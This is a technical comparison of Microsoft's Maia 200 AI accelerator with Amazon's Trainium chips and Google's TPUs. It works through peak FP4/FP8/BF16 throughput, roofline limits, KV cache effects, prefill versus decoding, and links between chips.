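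Trainium3's specifications suggest that Amazon designed it with inference in mind. According to AWS, the BF16 rate, which matters a lot in training, rose only from 667 TFLOPS in Trainium2 to 671 in Trainium3. The FP8 rate almost doubled, memory bandwidth rose by 70% and memory capacity by 50%. These three increases all help with inference, although FP8 and memory are useful in training as well.

Amazon also redesigned the network between chips. Trainium2 chips connect only to their neighbours. Some versions of Trainium3 use switches to connect every chip in a group of 64 or 144 to every other, according to Patel and colleagues. They think this works better for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token to a few specialised parts of the model, called experts, that may be on different chips.

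Other features are for training. For example, Trainium3 supports stochastic rounding, which rounds a number up or down at random, with the closer value more likely. This keeps tiny updates to a model's weights from being rounded away every time. An inference chip has little need for it because inference doesn't update the weights.

Trainium has had more success with inference than with training. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *Amazon’s AI Self Sufficiency*, wrote that Trainium2 was not a proven training chip and expected most of its volume to go to language-model inference. Chen and Patel (2026), in *Amazon’s Trainium Takes a Strike at the Training King*, reported that Anthropic was running production inference on both Trainium2 and Trainium3. They attribute the difference to software. Researchers who train models constantly try new designs and need software that supports all of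 them, whereas a model in service changes slowly, so engineers have time to tune its code. Amazon has since improved its training software, and Chen and Patel liked what they tried, despite a few bugs.

Trainium3 has also done well in an inference benchmark. *AWS Challenger* (Chen, Shan and Gao, 2026) replayed real sessions of AI coding agents on several kinds of accelerator and compared their output relative to total cost of ownership. On that measure, Trainium3 beat every other chip tested except Nvidia's newer Vera Rubin, at every response speed. Amazon's engineers helped to validate the experiments. The post does not list Maia 200 among the chips benchmarked. Trainium3's weak point was the wait for the first token, which depends mostly on prefill. Arithmetic speed matters most in prefill, so a chip with a higher peak speed might have an advantage there. Better software might also shorten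 the wait.

heise's point still has some merit. On 1 December 2026, Amazon announced Trainium3SR, a system that pairs Trainium3 with a new chip built around fast SRAM. Trainium3 does the prefill and the new chip does the decoding. *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference* (Dotson, 2026) reports that Ergo generates 400 tokens per second on Trainium3 alone and up to 2,200 on the combined system. Amazon evidently thought Trainium3 was too slow at decoding for customers who want the fastest answers. But Maia 200 also keeps its weights mostly in HBM, so the same limit may well apply to it.

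Trainium3 is a general-purpose AI chip that customers use heavily for inference, so Microsoft was right to compare Maia 200 with it. The comparison will matter to more buyers from 2027, when Amazon plans to sell Trainium3 outside its own cloud, according to Xie and colleagues.

### Trainium4

Amazon's next chip, Trainium4, would overtake Maia 200 in FP4. Amazon first described it in December 2025, with targets of at least six times Trainium3's FP4 performance and three times its FP8 performance, according to NAND Research's *AWS Trainium3*. Since Trainium3 runs both formats at the same rate, these targets imply that Trainium4 would run FP4 about twice as fast as FP8, as Maia 200 does.

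Amazon has since raised the FP4 target. Haranas (2026), in *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote*, reports that AWS's chief executive, Matt Garman, now promises ten times Trainium3's FP4 compute and five times its memory bandwidth. Applied to Trainium3's published specifications, the new multiples give the following:

| | Target in December 2025 | Target in December 2026 | Implied Trainium4 figure | Maia 200 |
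|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak | 6× Trainium3 | 10× Trainium3 | 25,170 TFLOPS | 10,145 TFLOPS |
| HBM bandwidth | 4× | 5× | 24.5 TB/s | 7 TB/s |
| HBM capacity | 2× | 2× | 288 GB | 216 GB |

Trainium4 would have about 2.5 times Maia 200's peak FP4 performance and 3.5 times its memory bandwidth. A single system will link up to 1,152 chips, according to *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), from the Chinese technology outlet 智东西. 智东西 credits AI agents with part of the improvement. AWS had them run hundreds of power-saving experiments in parallel, and in under a week they made one important circuit 30% more efficient, which used to take months.

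Garman also said that Trainium4 will be twice as power-efficient as Trainium3. If he meant FP4 operations per watt, a chip with ten times the throughput would draw five times the power, or 3,500 W if Trainium3 draws 700 W. That would be a lot for one chip, so he may have meant another measure of efficiency.

The new storage method Diamant describes is meant to make the FP4 speed usable for more models. It encodes up to 256 numbers together rather than rounding each one separately, and uses between 1 and 6 bits for each, according to Le Fil IA. Diamant says it reaches 98% of the theoretical limit on precision. For 4-bit numbers, that would be about 3.9 effective bits, compared with about 3 today. As with Maia 200, its value will depend on how well models score when they use it.

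These are still targets for an unreleased chip. Amazon expects the first Trainium4 servers to enter production in the second half of 2027. Microsoft plans to start producing Maia 300 the same year, so its main competitor to Trainium4 may be Maia 300 rather than Maia 200.

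## How large is the edge over Google's TPU v7?

Maia 200's peak FP8 throughput is 5,072 TFLOPS and TPU v7's is 4,614, so Microsoft's chip leads by about 10%. The gap is much wider in the other two formats, and in BF16 it favours Google.

| Format | Maia 200 (TFLOPS) | TPU v7 (TFLOPS) | Maia 200 ÷ TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1,268 | 2,307 | 0.55 |
| FP8 | 5,072 | 4,614 | 1.10 |
| FP4 | 10,145 | none (4,614 at its FP8 rate) | 2.20 |

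Maia 200's FP8 lead is small enough that a lower clock speed could erase it. Microsoft ran its matrix tests at 2 GHz, while the advertised peak implies 2.15 GHz. At 2 GHz, Maia 200 reaches 4,719 TFLOPS in FP8, 2% more than the TPU v7. Below about 1.96 GHz, the lead disappears unless the TPU also slows down under load.

### How TPU v7 computes

A TPU v7 consists of two chiplets, separate pieces of silicon in one package. Each has a TensorCore, which does most of the computing, and its own 96 GiB of HBM. A TensorCore contains a scalar unit for single numbers, a vector unit for long lists of numbers, and several matrix units.

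The matrix units are systolic arrays, grids of multipliers that pass numbers from neighbour to neighbour. The grid reads a number from memory once and uses it at each multiplier it passes through, as Google Cloud's *Tensor Processing Units* explains. A grid 256 multipliers wide can therefore use a number 256 times after reading it once.

Google Cloud's specifications for TPU v7 don't include the size of the grids or the clock speed. XPU.pub's *Google Adds FP8 to Ironwood TPU; Can It Beat Blackwell?* infers 256 by 256 for 16-bit numbers, the same as in the previous generation. Eight such grids running at 2.2 GHz would give 8 × 256 × 256 × 2 × 2.2 billion, or 2,307 TFLOPS, which is exactly Google's BF16 figure. (XPU.pub arrived at 1.1 GHz because it assumed that FP8 would run four times as fast as 16-bit arithmetic. Google's figures show that it runs twice as fast.)

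If this is right, TPU v7 can do about 1.05 million FP8 multiply-adds per cycle, and Maia 200, with 36 tiles, can do about 1.18 million. Maia 200 therefore does 12.5% more per cycle, but its slightly slower clock reduces the lead to 10%.

TPU v7 has about 128 MB of SRAM, which Google calls VMEM, between the HBM and the matrix units. That is less than half of Maia 200's 272 MB. The 128 MB figure follows from *Inside the eighth-generation TPU* (Gupta and Mugazambi, 2026), which gives 384 MB for a newer TPU and describes it as three times as much as before.

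Software treats the two chiplets as separate devices, so a machine with four chips appears to have eight devices. Anything larger than 96 GiB has to be split across devices, even on a single chip. According to Google Cloud, the link between the two chiplets is six times as fast as one of the links between chips. The 4,614 TFLOPS figure is the total for both chiplets, and the chip can approach it only if the software keeps both busy.

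Each chiplet also has two SparseCores, which handle irregular memory access and can take over some of the communication between chips. This can noticeably affect speed without changing the peak figure. *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead* (Ibarra, Quilici and Shan, 2026), the SemiAnalysis post with the TPU benchmarks, describes how Google moved one such communication step to the SparseCores and overlapped its stages. Throughput rose by 4% to 14% on requests with prompts of about 8,000 tokens and answers of about 1,000.

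In 2025 Google Cloud wrote that Ironwood "is built for inference", but customers also train models on it. Anthropic, which has committed to more than a million TPU v7 chips, uses them mainly for training, according to Ibarra and colleagues. Training still relies heavily on BF16, so Google had good reason to make BF16 fast. Microsoft did not design Maia 200 for training, so it could give up BF16 speed.

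### Why Maia 200 is slower in BF16

Each of Maia 200's tiles has two engines. The Tile Tensor Unit multiplies matrices, and Dighe and Levin list its formats as FP8, FP6 and FP4. The more flexible Tile Vector Processor applies one instruction to many numbers at once and handles BF16, FP16 and FP32 as well as FP8. NAND Research attributes the chip's BF16 peak to the vector units. If that is right, a BF16 matrix multiplication can't use the chip's fastest hardware, whereas TPU v7's matrix units run both BF16 and FP8.

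Leaving BF16 out of the matrix unit saves a lot of chip area. BF16 has twice as many significant bits as the common form of FP8, so a BF16 multiplier needs roughly four times the circuitry of an FP8 multiplier. Microsoft could use the space for more 8-bit and 4-bit multipliers.

But 1,268 TFLOPS is surprisingly large for vector units. It works out to 8,192 multiply-adds per cycle in each of 36 tiles. An ordinary vector processor takes in two new numbers for each multiplication. At 16 bits each, that would require about 2,500 TB per second across the chip, more than 30 times what the SRAM can supply. So either the vector processor reuses numbers much as a matrix unit does, or the matrix unit has a slower BF16 mode. Dighe and Levin call the matrix unit "optimized" for the shorter formats, which doesn't rule out a BF16 mode.

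The BF16 peak is the same in both cases, but if BF16 matrix multiplications run on the vector processor, they delay other work. A model also needs that processor for steps such as softmax, which turns scores into probabilities. Those steps have to wait while the matrix unit sits idle.

### What still needs BF16

Some models need to run entirely in BF16 because nobody has yet shown that they work well enough in fewer bits. An operator can convert such a model to FP8 but then has to check its answers. NAND Research warns that teams needing BF16 for quality may find Maia 200 too slow and have to rent more expensive GPUs.

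More often, a model runs mostly in FP8 or FP4 and keeps a few sensitive parts in BF16. One example is the router in a mixture-of-experts model, which selects the experts that process each token. A small rounding error can change which experts it selects. Another example is the last layer, which scores every possible next token.

Softmax and normalisation (which keeps a layer's numbers in a manageable range) also tend to need more precision. But they aren't matrix multiplications, and Google's chips run them on the vector unit, so TPU v7's 2,307 TFLOPS in BF16 doesn't measure how fast it handles them.

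Even a small amount of BF16 matrix work can cancel Maia 200's lead. A BF16 operation takes Maia 200 four times as long as an FP8 operation, but it takes TPU v7 only twice as long. If *b* is the share of the arithmetic in BF16 and the rest is in FP8, the ratio of Maia 200's peak throughput to TPU v7's is:

ratio = 1.10 × (1 + *b*) ÷ (1 + 3*b*)

Maia 200 and TPU v7 are equally fast when about 5% of the arithmetic is in BF16. At 10%, TPU v7 is 8% faster, and at 25% it is 27% faster. These results assume that arithmetic is the bottleneck, which is often not the case during decoding.

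### The blank FP4 entry

Ibarra and colleagues confirm that TPU v7 has no native FP4 arithmetic, so heise online's copy of Microsoft's table is correct to show a dash for the chip's FP4 entry.

The TPU v7 can still run a 4-bit model at its FP8 rate, according to XPU.pub's *Google TPUv8*. This supports Shrout's use of 4,614 TFLOPS for the chip. Converting the numbers from FP4 to FP8 loses no accuracy, since every FP4 value is also an FP8 value.

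Comparing one chip's FP4 speed with another's FP8 speed is fair if the answers are equally good, because customers have no reason to care how many bits the chip used to produce them. The comparison is fairest for a model that its developer trained to run in 4 bits, since running it with more bits would add little accuracy.

Google makes the same kind of comparison between its own chips. It advertises a 2.7-fold increase in training compute from TPU v7 to the newer TPU 8t, which matches the ratio of TPU 8t's peak of 12.6 petaFLOPS in FP4 to TPU v7's 4.614 petaFLOPS in FP8.

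The comparison is unfair if the model gives worse answers in FP4. Ibarra and colleagues found that models lost quality when Nvidia's GPUs served them in FP4, so their main comparison with TPU v7 used FP8 on both companies' chips. They still rank Nvidia ahead when its GPUs use FP4. TPU v7's lack of FP4 is therefore a disadvantage whenever a customer can accept the lower quality.

Maia 200's 2.2-fold lead may also fall to 10% if the activations are in FP8. With the mixture of 60% FP4, 30% FP8 and 10% BF16, Maia 200 is about 2.6 times as fast as Trainium3 but only about 21% faster than TPU v7.

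### Is Maia 200 the "most performant" hyperscaler chip?

Dighe and Levin made nearly the same claim as Guthrie, calling Maia 200 "the highest performance chip of any custom cloud accelerator today". Neither post limits the claim to a number format or to inference.

Microsoft's claim is too broad, because TPU v7 is 1.8 times as fast as Maia 200 in BF16. Microsoft could reasonably reply that Maia 200 is an inference chip and that inference is moving to lower-precision formats. That would justify only the narrower claim that Maia 200 is the fastest of the three at low-precision inference arithmetic.

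The ranking also depends on what counts as one chip. Maia 200's processor is a single piece of silicon with an estimated area of 836 mm², close to the largest that current manufacturing equipment can print, according to NAND Research. TPU v7 needs two chiplets to reach its peak. Per piece of silicon, Maia 200 is 2.2 times as fast in FP8 and even slightly ahead in BF16, with 1,268 TFLOPS against 1,153. This reflects well on Microsoft's engineers but matters little to an operator, who buys or rents the whole package.

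Google leads in FP8 when the comparison is between the largest groups of chips that each company can connect on one scale-up network. Google's 9,216 chips have a combined peak of 42.5 exaFLOPS (an exaFLOPS is a thousand petaFLOPS), and Microsoft's 6,144 chips have 31.2 exaFLOPS. In FP4, Microsoft's group reaches 62.3 exaFLOPS. These totals matter more for training than for inference, because many deployed models need far fewer chips.

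### Google's newer TPUs

On 22 April 2026, three months after Microsoft's announcement, Google introduced two chips with native FP4 arithmetic. TPU 8t is mainly for training and TPU 8i mainly for inference, though Vahdat writes in *Our eighth generation TPUs* that both can run either kind of work. On 9 November, Vahdat (2026) announced two more systems in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*. TPU 8tx uses the same silicon as TPU 8t and is for customers with strict security requirements. TPU 8i Max combines two TPU 8i chips in one package.

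| | Maia 200 | TPU v7 | TPU 8t | TPU 8i | TPU 8i Max |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 peak (petaFLOPS) | 10.1 | none | 12.6 | 10.1 | about 20.2 |
| HBM capacity (GB) | 216 | 192 | 216 | 288 | not published |
| HBM bandwidth (TB/s) | 7.0 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 8.6 | about 17.2 |
| SRAM (MB) | 272 | about 128 | 128 | 384 | about 768 |

Tom's Hardware's *Google adds two new specialized chips for AI agents and security* calculated the figures for TPU 8i Max by doubling those of TPU 8i. Google has said that compute, SRAM and memory bandwidth all double but has not published the numbers.

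TPU 8t's FP4 peak is 24% higher than Maia 200's. Google hasn't given an FP8 figure for the chip, but Gupta and Mugazambi write that native FP4 doubles the throughput of its matrix units. That implies an FP8 peak of about 6.3 petaFLOPS, also 24% above Maia 200's. Some functions can't use the FP4 speed because they still need longer formats, as Google acknowledged in an August conference talk covered in ServeTheHome's *Google's TPUv8s for Training and Inference at Hot Chips 2026*.

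TPU 8i is harder to compare because Google's figures don't make clear whether its peak of 10.1 petaFLOPS is for FP4 or FP8. Gupta and Mugazambi list it as the FP4 peak. But heise's *Google introduces two TPUs as alternatives to Nvidia's AI accelerators* reports that a group of 1,152 chips reaches 11.6 exaFLOPS in FP8, which also works out to 10.1 petaFLOPS per chip.

The simplest explanation is that TPU 8i runs FP4 and FP8 at the same rate, as Trainium3 does. It would then match Maia 200 in FP4 and be twice as fast in FP8. Alternatively, one of the two figures may have the wrong label. If 10.1 is only the FP4 peak and FP8 runs at half that rate, TPU 8i and Maia 200 are within 1% of each other in both formats. Gupta and Mugazambi mention FP4 doubling the rate only when they describe TPU 8t, which favours the first explanation.

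Google promised in April that TPU 8t and TPU 8i would be generally available later in 2026. In mid-November, Google Cloud's product page still listed all four systems as "coming soon", and TPU v7 remained the newest TPU customers could rent. Microsoft's January ranking therefore still holds against the Google chips on the market, with the same exception for BF16. Among announced chips, Maia 200 has lost first place in FP4 to TPU 8t, and TPU 8i Max would double its peak.

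## How much of the peak lead can turn into generated tokens?

Maia 200's fourfold FP4 lead over Trainium3 can turn into tokens only when the chips do a lot of arithmetic with each byte they read from memory. Prefill usually meets that condition, but decoding often doesn't. Memory bandwidth then limits their speed, and Maia 200 has only 1.43 times as much bandwidth as Trainium3 and slightly less than TPU v7.

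### The roofline model

The roofline model gives the shortest time in which a chip could finish a piece of work. The chip has to move data from memory and do arithmetic on it. At best it does both at once, so the slower of the two sets the limit:

minimum time = the larger of (bytes moved ÷ memory bandwidth) and (operations ÷ peak throughput)

Arithmetic intensity is the number of operations the work needs per byte moved. Each chip has a balance point, which is its peak throughput divided by its memory bandwidth. Work with an intensity below the balance point is memory-bound, and a higher peak would not speed it up. Work above it is compute-bound. (On a graph of speed against intensity, the limit slopes upwards and then turns flat, hence the name.)

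The chips' balance points, in operations per byte, are:

| Format | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 1,449 | 514 | none (624 at its FP8 rate) |
| FP8 | 725 | 514 | 624 |
| BF16 | 181 | 137 | 312 |

Xu and colleagues give 674 for FP8 and 169 for BF16, because their test system ran at 2 GHz.

A chip with a high balance point needs more work per byte to keep its multipliers busy, so a high figure is not an advantage in itself. In their 2024 article on Trainium2, Patel and colleagues calculated that the chip had a BF16 balance point of about 226, compared with 300 to 560 for its rivals from Google and Nvidia. They thought Amazon's lower figure might be the right choice, because the arithmetic intensity of new models was growing slowly. Microsoft chose a high balance point for Maia 200, at least in FP4.

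*AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026) puts the intensity of decoding for a single user at roughly one to two operations per byte. The figure depends on the number format. One multiply-add per weight works out to one operation per byte in BF16, two in FP8 and four in FP4. All of these are below 1% of the balance point on all three chips.

### A worked example

Suppose a model uses 40 billion weights for every token and stores each in 4 bits, for a total of 20 GB. At each decoding step, the chip reads the 20 GB once and does 80 billion operations for each request in the batch. These figures exclude all other traffic for now, including the KV cache.

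Reading the weights takes at least 2.86 milliseconds on Maia 200, 4.08 on Trainium3 and 2.70 on TPU v7, regardless of batch size. The arithmetic takes 0.008 milliseconds per request on Maia 200, 0.032 on Trainium3 and 0.017 on TPU v7, which has to compute in FP8. The arithmetic therefore becomes the bottleneck at a batch of about 128 requests on Trainium3, 156 on TPU v7 and 362 on Maia 200.

The table gives the most tokens per second that each chip could generate:

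| Batch size | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | Maia 200 ÷ Trainium3 | Maia 200 ÷ TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 350 | 245 | 370 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 32 | 11,200 | 7,800 | 11,800 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 128 | 44,800 | 31,400 | 47,400 | 1.43 | 0.95 |
| 256 | 89,600 | 31,500 | 57,700 | 2.85 | 1.55 |
| 362 or more | 126,800 | 31,500 | 57,700 | 4.03 | 2.20 |

Up to a batch size of about 128, Maia 200 leads Trainium3 only by the ratio of their memory bandwidths. Above that, its lead grows because Trainium3 has reached its arithmetic limit while Maia 200 still has unused arithmetic capacity. Maia 200 overtakes TPU v7 at a batch size of about 165.

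The right-hand columns depend on Maia 200 using its full FP4 rate. If it multiplies FP8 activations by FP4 weights at its FP8 rate, it becomes compute-bound at a batch size of 181, and its lead is at most 2.02x over Trainium3 and 1.10x over TPU v7. The small-batch lead over Trainium3 is also slightly uncertain because AWS gives that chip's memory bandwidth as 4.9 TB per second in its specifications but 4.7 in its programming manual. With the lower figure, Maia 200's lead is 1.49x.

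These token rates are upper limits rather than predictions, and the ratios between them don't limit the real lead. That lead could exceed 1.43 at a small batch if Microsoft's software gets closer to its chip's limit than Amazon's does, or vanish if Microsoft's falls further short. Using measured ceilings makes the model more realistic. *From Throughput to Deployment Decisions* (2026), which applies the roofline to models running on personal devices, uses bandwidth and throughput from tests of each device instead of its specifications.

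### The KV cache

The largest omission from the example is the KV cache. The chip must read each request's cache at every step, and the cache grows with the length of the text:

bytes per token = 2 × layers × KV heads × numbers per head × bytes per number

The 2 accounts for the keys and values in the cache, and a KV head is one set of them within a layer. Xu and colleagues use the example of Qwen 2.5 7B, a small open-weight model with 28 layers, 4 KV heads, 128 numbers per head and 2 bytes per number. Its cache takes up about 57 kB per token, or 0.94 GB for a text of 16,384 tokens.

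Suppose each request in the worked example has a 1 GB cache. Each request then adds 80 billion operations and 1 GB of memory reads, so the intensity can't rise much above 80 operations per byte, however large the batch. That is far below every chip's FP4 or FP8 balance point. At any equal batch size, Maia 200 therefore stays 1.43 times as fast as Trainium3 and slightly slower than TPU v7.

Memory capacity also limits the batch. After the 20 GB of weights, Maia 200 has room for 196 such caches, TPU v7 for 172 and Trainium3 for 124. With its memory full, each chip could generate at most the following:

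| | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests in the batch | 196 | 124 | 172 |
| Time per step (ms) | 30.9 | 29.4 | 25.9 |
| Tokens per second | 6,350 | 4,220 | 6,630 |

Maia 200's larger memory raises its lead over Trainium3 to 1.5 times. Xu and colleagues give 20 to 30 milliseconds per token as a typical target. The steps already take about that long, so a chip with more memory could not use a much larger batch without exceeding it.

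In this example, Trainium3 can become compute-bound only if each cache is smaller than about 156 MB, or about 2,700 tokens at 57 kB per token. For Maia 200, the limit is about 55 MB, or about 960 tokens. Maia 200 could therefore reach its fourfold lead in decoding only with very large batches of short exchanges.

Many models shrink the cache by letting several attention heads share one set of keys and values, and operators can shrink it further by storing it in fewer bits. Storing it in FP8 instead of BF16 doubles the lengths above. Speculative decoding guesses several tokens with little compute and then has the main model check them together, so that one reading of the weights and cache serves several tokens. Checking four tokens at a time would raise the ceiling in the 1 GB example from about 80 operations per byte to about 320, still below Trainium3's 514. Longer texts, however, enlarge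 the cache. Xu and colleagues expect contexts of hundreds of thousands to millions of tokens, and a million tokens at Qwen's rate would take up 57 GB for a single request.

Batching doesn't reduce the cache reads needed per token, because no request can use another's cache. In Qwen 2.5 7B, seven attention heads share each set of keys and values, so the chip does seven multiply-adds with each two-byte number it reads. Each multiply-add counts as two operations, which gives 7 operations per byte at any batch size.

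*Mind the Memory Gap* (Recasens, Agullo et al., 2025) observed this on an Nvidia H100 GPU, running four models with 1.3 to 13 billion weights and increasing the batch until the memory was full. The arithmetic intensity of the matrix multiplications rose with the batch, but that of attention barely changed. During attention, the GPU spent more than half of its cycles waiting for data. One model, OPT-2.7B, generated 225 tokens per second at a batch of 1 and 7,607 at a batch of 256, about 34 times as many. Throughput levelled off because the GPU had run out of memory bandwidth, although researchers had often attributed such plateaus to a lack of arithmetic capacity.

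These models are old and small, and their attention heads don't share keys and values, which makes the cache unusually slow to read. The result may be less extreme for newer models. *SLIM* (2026) describes the causes of the plateau as poorly understood and earlier explanations based on the cache as "conceptual".

On the day Microsoft announced the chip, Gartner's *Microsoft’s Maia 200 Rewrites the Rules of Agent Intelligence per Watt* (2026) called FLOPs "a vanity metric" and said the real constraint for groups of AI agents is keeping large contexts in memory. That is nearly true for decoding with long contexts but wrong for prefill.

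### Prefill

During prefill, the chip reads the weights once for all the tokens in a prompt, so a long prompt has the same effect as a large batch. For a 2,000-token prompt, the example model performs 160 trillion operations and reads 20 GB of weights. This is 8,000 operations per byte, well above every chip's balance point. The minimum time is 16 milliseconds on Maia 200, 35 on TPU v7 and 64 on Trainium3, so the peak ratios of 2.2 and 4.03 apply in full if Maia 200 can run both weights and activations in FP4.

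*FengHuang* (2025) estimates that Qwen3, a newer model family, needs about 100 times as many bytes per operation in decode as in prefill. It adds that prefill is becoming more memory-bound as models become sparser, using a smaller share of their weights for each token.

How much a service gains from Maia 200's peak therefore depends on the lengths of its prompts and answers. The next table gives the example model's minimum chip time per request, summed over the two phases. The calculation uses Qwen 2.5 7B's cache of 57 kB per token and a decoding batch of 64, so each request's share of a decoding step counts as 1/64 of the step's time. It leaves out the arithmetic in attention.

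| Request | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 | Lead over Trainium3 | Lead over TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000-token prompt, 1,000-token answer | 177 ms | 418 ms | 247 ms | 2.35 | 1.39 |
| 1,000-token prompt, 8,000-token answer | 693 ms | 1,010 ms | 665 ms | 1.46 | 0.96 |

The workload in the first row resembles a document summarisation service, and the one in the second row resembles a reasoning model that writes a long chain of thought. If Maia 200 must compute at its FP8 rate, its leads in the first row fall to 1.74 and 1.03.

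Operators can also avoid some prefill. Many prompts begin with text that the system has already processed, such as standing instructions or earlier turns of a conversation. Some serving software keeps the KV cache for that text and reuses it, as Recasens and colleagues describe. This saves arithmetic, but decoding must still read the cache, so a high peak becomes less valuable.

Maia 200's power controls suggest that Microsoft's engineers expected decoding to need less arithmetic than the chip can do. The chip has separate clocks for arithmetic and memory. According to Xu and colleagues, Microsoft can set both high on chips that do prefill and lower only the arithmetic clock on chips that do decoding. The lower clock reduces a decoding chip's peak arithmetic rate below the advertised figure.

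### Mixture-of-experts models

The example assumes that every request uses the same 40 billion weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, different tokens use different experts, so a larger batch makes the chips read more weights.

Suppose the model has 400 billion weights, or 200 GB in 4 bits, and still uses 40 billion for each token. With one request, the chips read 20 GB per step. With a very large batch, the tokens together use almost every expert, so the chips read nearly all 200 GB, but the arithmetic per request is the same as before. The batch at which arithmetic becomes the bottleneck is therefore ten times as large, about 1,280 requests for Trainium3 and 3,620 for Maia 200. Below about 1,280 requests, memory bandwidth still determines how the chips compare.

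Operators can reach such batches by spreading the experts over many chips and pooling the chips' requests. On 16 Maia chips, 3,620 requests is about 226 per chip. Each chip then reads only its own experts' weights and processes tokens from the whole group. But the KV caches for all the requests still have to fit in memory, and the chips have to send each token to wherever its experts are, so the links between chips are important.

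### What on-chip SRAM can change

Maia 200's SRAM is 11 times as fast as its HBM, so for data already in SRAM the FP4 balance point falls from 1,449 operations per byte to 127.

The chip's 272 MB of SRAM holds only 1.4% of the example's 20 GB of weights. The chip has to fetch the rest from HBM at every step, so keeping some weights in SRAM hardly changes the limit. An operator could split the weights over about 74 chips to keep them all in SRAM, but the chips would then probably spend most of their time exchanging results.

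SRAM is more useful for avoiding unnecessary HBM traffic. The worked example counts each weight once and assumes that intermediate results never go to HBM, but a poorly arranged program writes many of them to HBM and reads them back. Dighe and Levin list several ways to avoid extra HBM traffic on Maia 200. A matrix multiplication can keep partial results in each tile's SRAM, attention can keep its working data there, and the chip can fetch a block of data from HBM once and broadcast it to several clusters of tiles. Using SRAM well therefore moves a chip closer to its roofline but doesn't raise the roofline.

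The effect can still be large. *NeuronMLP* (2025) tested this kind of rearrangement on Amazon's first-generation Trainium, with texts of about 1,000 to 32,000 tokens processed at once, as in prefill. Two versions of the same calculation each needed 2.18 trillion operations. The better-arranged version moved 2.5 GB of data instead of 6.5 GB and finished in 28 milliseconds instead of 37. It reached 85% of the chip's peak throughput, compared with 65% for the other version.

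The amount of SRAM gives Microsoft little advantage over Amazon, whose chip has almost as much, but it may give Microsoft some over Google.

### Links between chips

When several chips share a model, the roofline needs a third term: the bytes a chip sends divided by the bandwidth of its links. The published link bandwidths, counting both directions, are 2.8 TB per second for Maia 200, 2.2 to 2.56 for Trainium3 and 1.2 for TPU v7. Amazon's higher figure for Trainium3 seems to include spare capacity. Patel and colleagues report that 16 of the chip's 160 lanes are spares, which leaves about 1.15 TB per second in use each way.

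Maia 200's total is thus about 1.2 times Trainium3's usable bandwidth and 2.3 times TPU v7's.

Splitting the original 20 GB example over four chips shows how this can affect decoding speed. Each chip reads 5 GB per step, but the chips have to combine their results twice in every layer. If the model has 60 layers and uses 8,192 16-bit numbers per token, each chip has to send at least 377 MB per step at a batch size of 128.

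| Minimum time per step (ms) | Maia 200 | Trainium3 | TPU v7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading weights | 0.71 | 1.02 | 0.68 |
| Sending results | 0.27 | 0.33 | 0.63 |
| Both, one after the other | 0.98 | 1.35 | 1.30 |

If the software perfectly overlaps memory reads with communication between chips, Maia 200 is again 1.43 times as fast as Trainium3 and slightly slower than TPU v7. Without any overlap, it is 1.37 times as fast as Trainium3 and 1.33 times as fast as TPU v7. Maia 200's faster links could therefore more than make up for its memory being slightly slower than TPU v7's. The table favors TPU v7 because it assumes that four chips can use all of their links to reach each other.

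Delay matters as well as bandwidth. Xu and colleagues estimate that a small message through Maia 200's switches takes up to about 4 microseconds. The example has 120 exchanges per step, so this delay could add almost half a millisecond to each step. Messages within a directly linked group of four Maia 200 chips avoid it.

Most of Maia 200's link bandwidth stays inside these groups. Of the 1.4 TB per second each way, 1.0 goes to the other chips on the tray and 0.4 to the switches. Up to 48 chips can share the first tier of switches at 0.4 TB per second each. The links from that tier up to the next have a third of the capacity of the links down to the chips, so if every chip sent data beyond the first tier at once, each would get about 0.13 TB per second.

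Trainium3 divides its bandwidth more evenly. Each chip has about 0.5 TB per second each way to its neighbours on the same board, another 0.5 to the rest of its rack and 0.13 to the second rack. Maia 200's advantage in link bandwidth may therefore disappear for a model spread over a few dozen chips. But the switches in Amazon's early systems have too few ports to connect every pair of chips directly, so a message may need three or four hops.

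Each TPU v7 chip can exchange 0.1 TB per second in each direction with each of its six neighbours, according to Google Cloud. Data for a distant chip has to pass through other chips. This layout suits regular exchanges between neighbours better than mixture-of-experts traffic, which is why Amazon added switches to some versions of Trainium3.

A simulation of older hardware also suggests that links are a weak spot for Google. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (Ding, Oh et al., 2026) used recorded runs to estimate the effect of doubling link bandwidth. On small and medium workloads, the improvement was up to 100 times as large for Google's TPU v6e as for Nvidia's A100 GPUs. The ratio is so large partly because the A100s seldom waited for their links, so faster links barely helped them. The result may carry over to TPU v7, which has faster links than TPU v6e but also much faster arithmetic and memory.

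The size of each maker's largest linked system (9,216 chips for TPU v7, 6,144 for Maia 200 and 144 for Trainium3) is a poor guide to the speed of one model. Amazon's Ergo, at about 580 GB in MXFP4, would fit on one Maia tray, which has 864 GB, but would be slightly too large for four Trainium3 chips, which have 576 GB. Patel and colleagues consider Amazon's 64-chip system large enough for models with two to three trillion weights and see a clear benefit from 144 chips only above four trillion. Microsoft's main argument for its larger network, according to Shrout, is that an operator with many different jobs can schedule them more easily on whichever chips are free.

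### How much of the peak real inference reaches

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) measures how much of a chip's arithmetic capacity a model uses. It is the number of operations the model needs per second divided by the chip's peak. The studies here did not test Maia 200, Trainium3 or TPU v7, but they give an idea of the usual range.

*An Efficient vLLM-Based Inference Pipeline for Unified Audio Understanding and Generation* (2026) measured MFU on a single H100 for models that process and generate sound as well as text. With simple software and no batching, the Bagpiper model generated 53 tokens per second and used about 0.1% of the GPU's peak. With batching and better software, it generated 5,695 tokens per second, 108 times as many, but still used only 10% of the peak. A smaller model with 1.7 billion weights generated the most tokens per second but used 3.3%, because it did too little arithmetic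 per byte.

At 10% of its FP4 peak, Maia 200 would do about 1,015 TFLOPS, which Trainium3 could match at 40% of its own peak. A service running at that level would not need the rest of Maia 200's multipliers and would gain more from faster memory.

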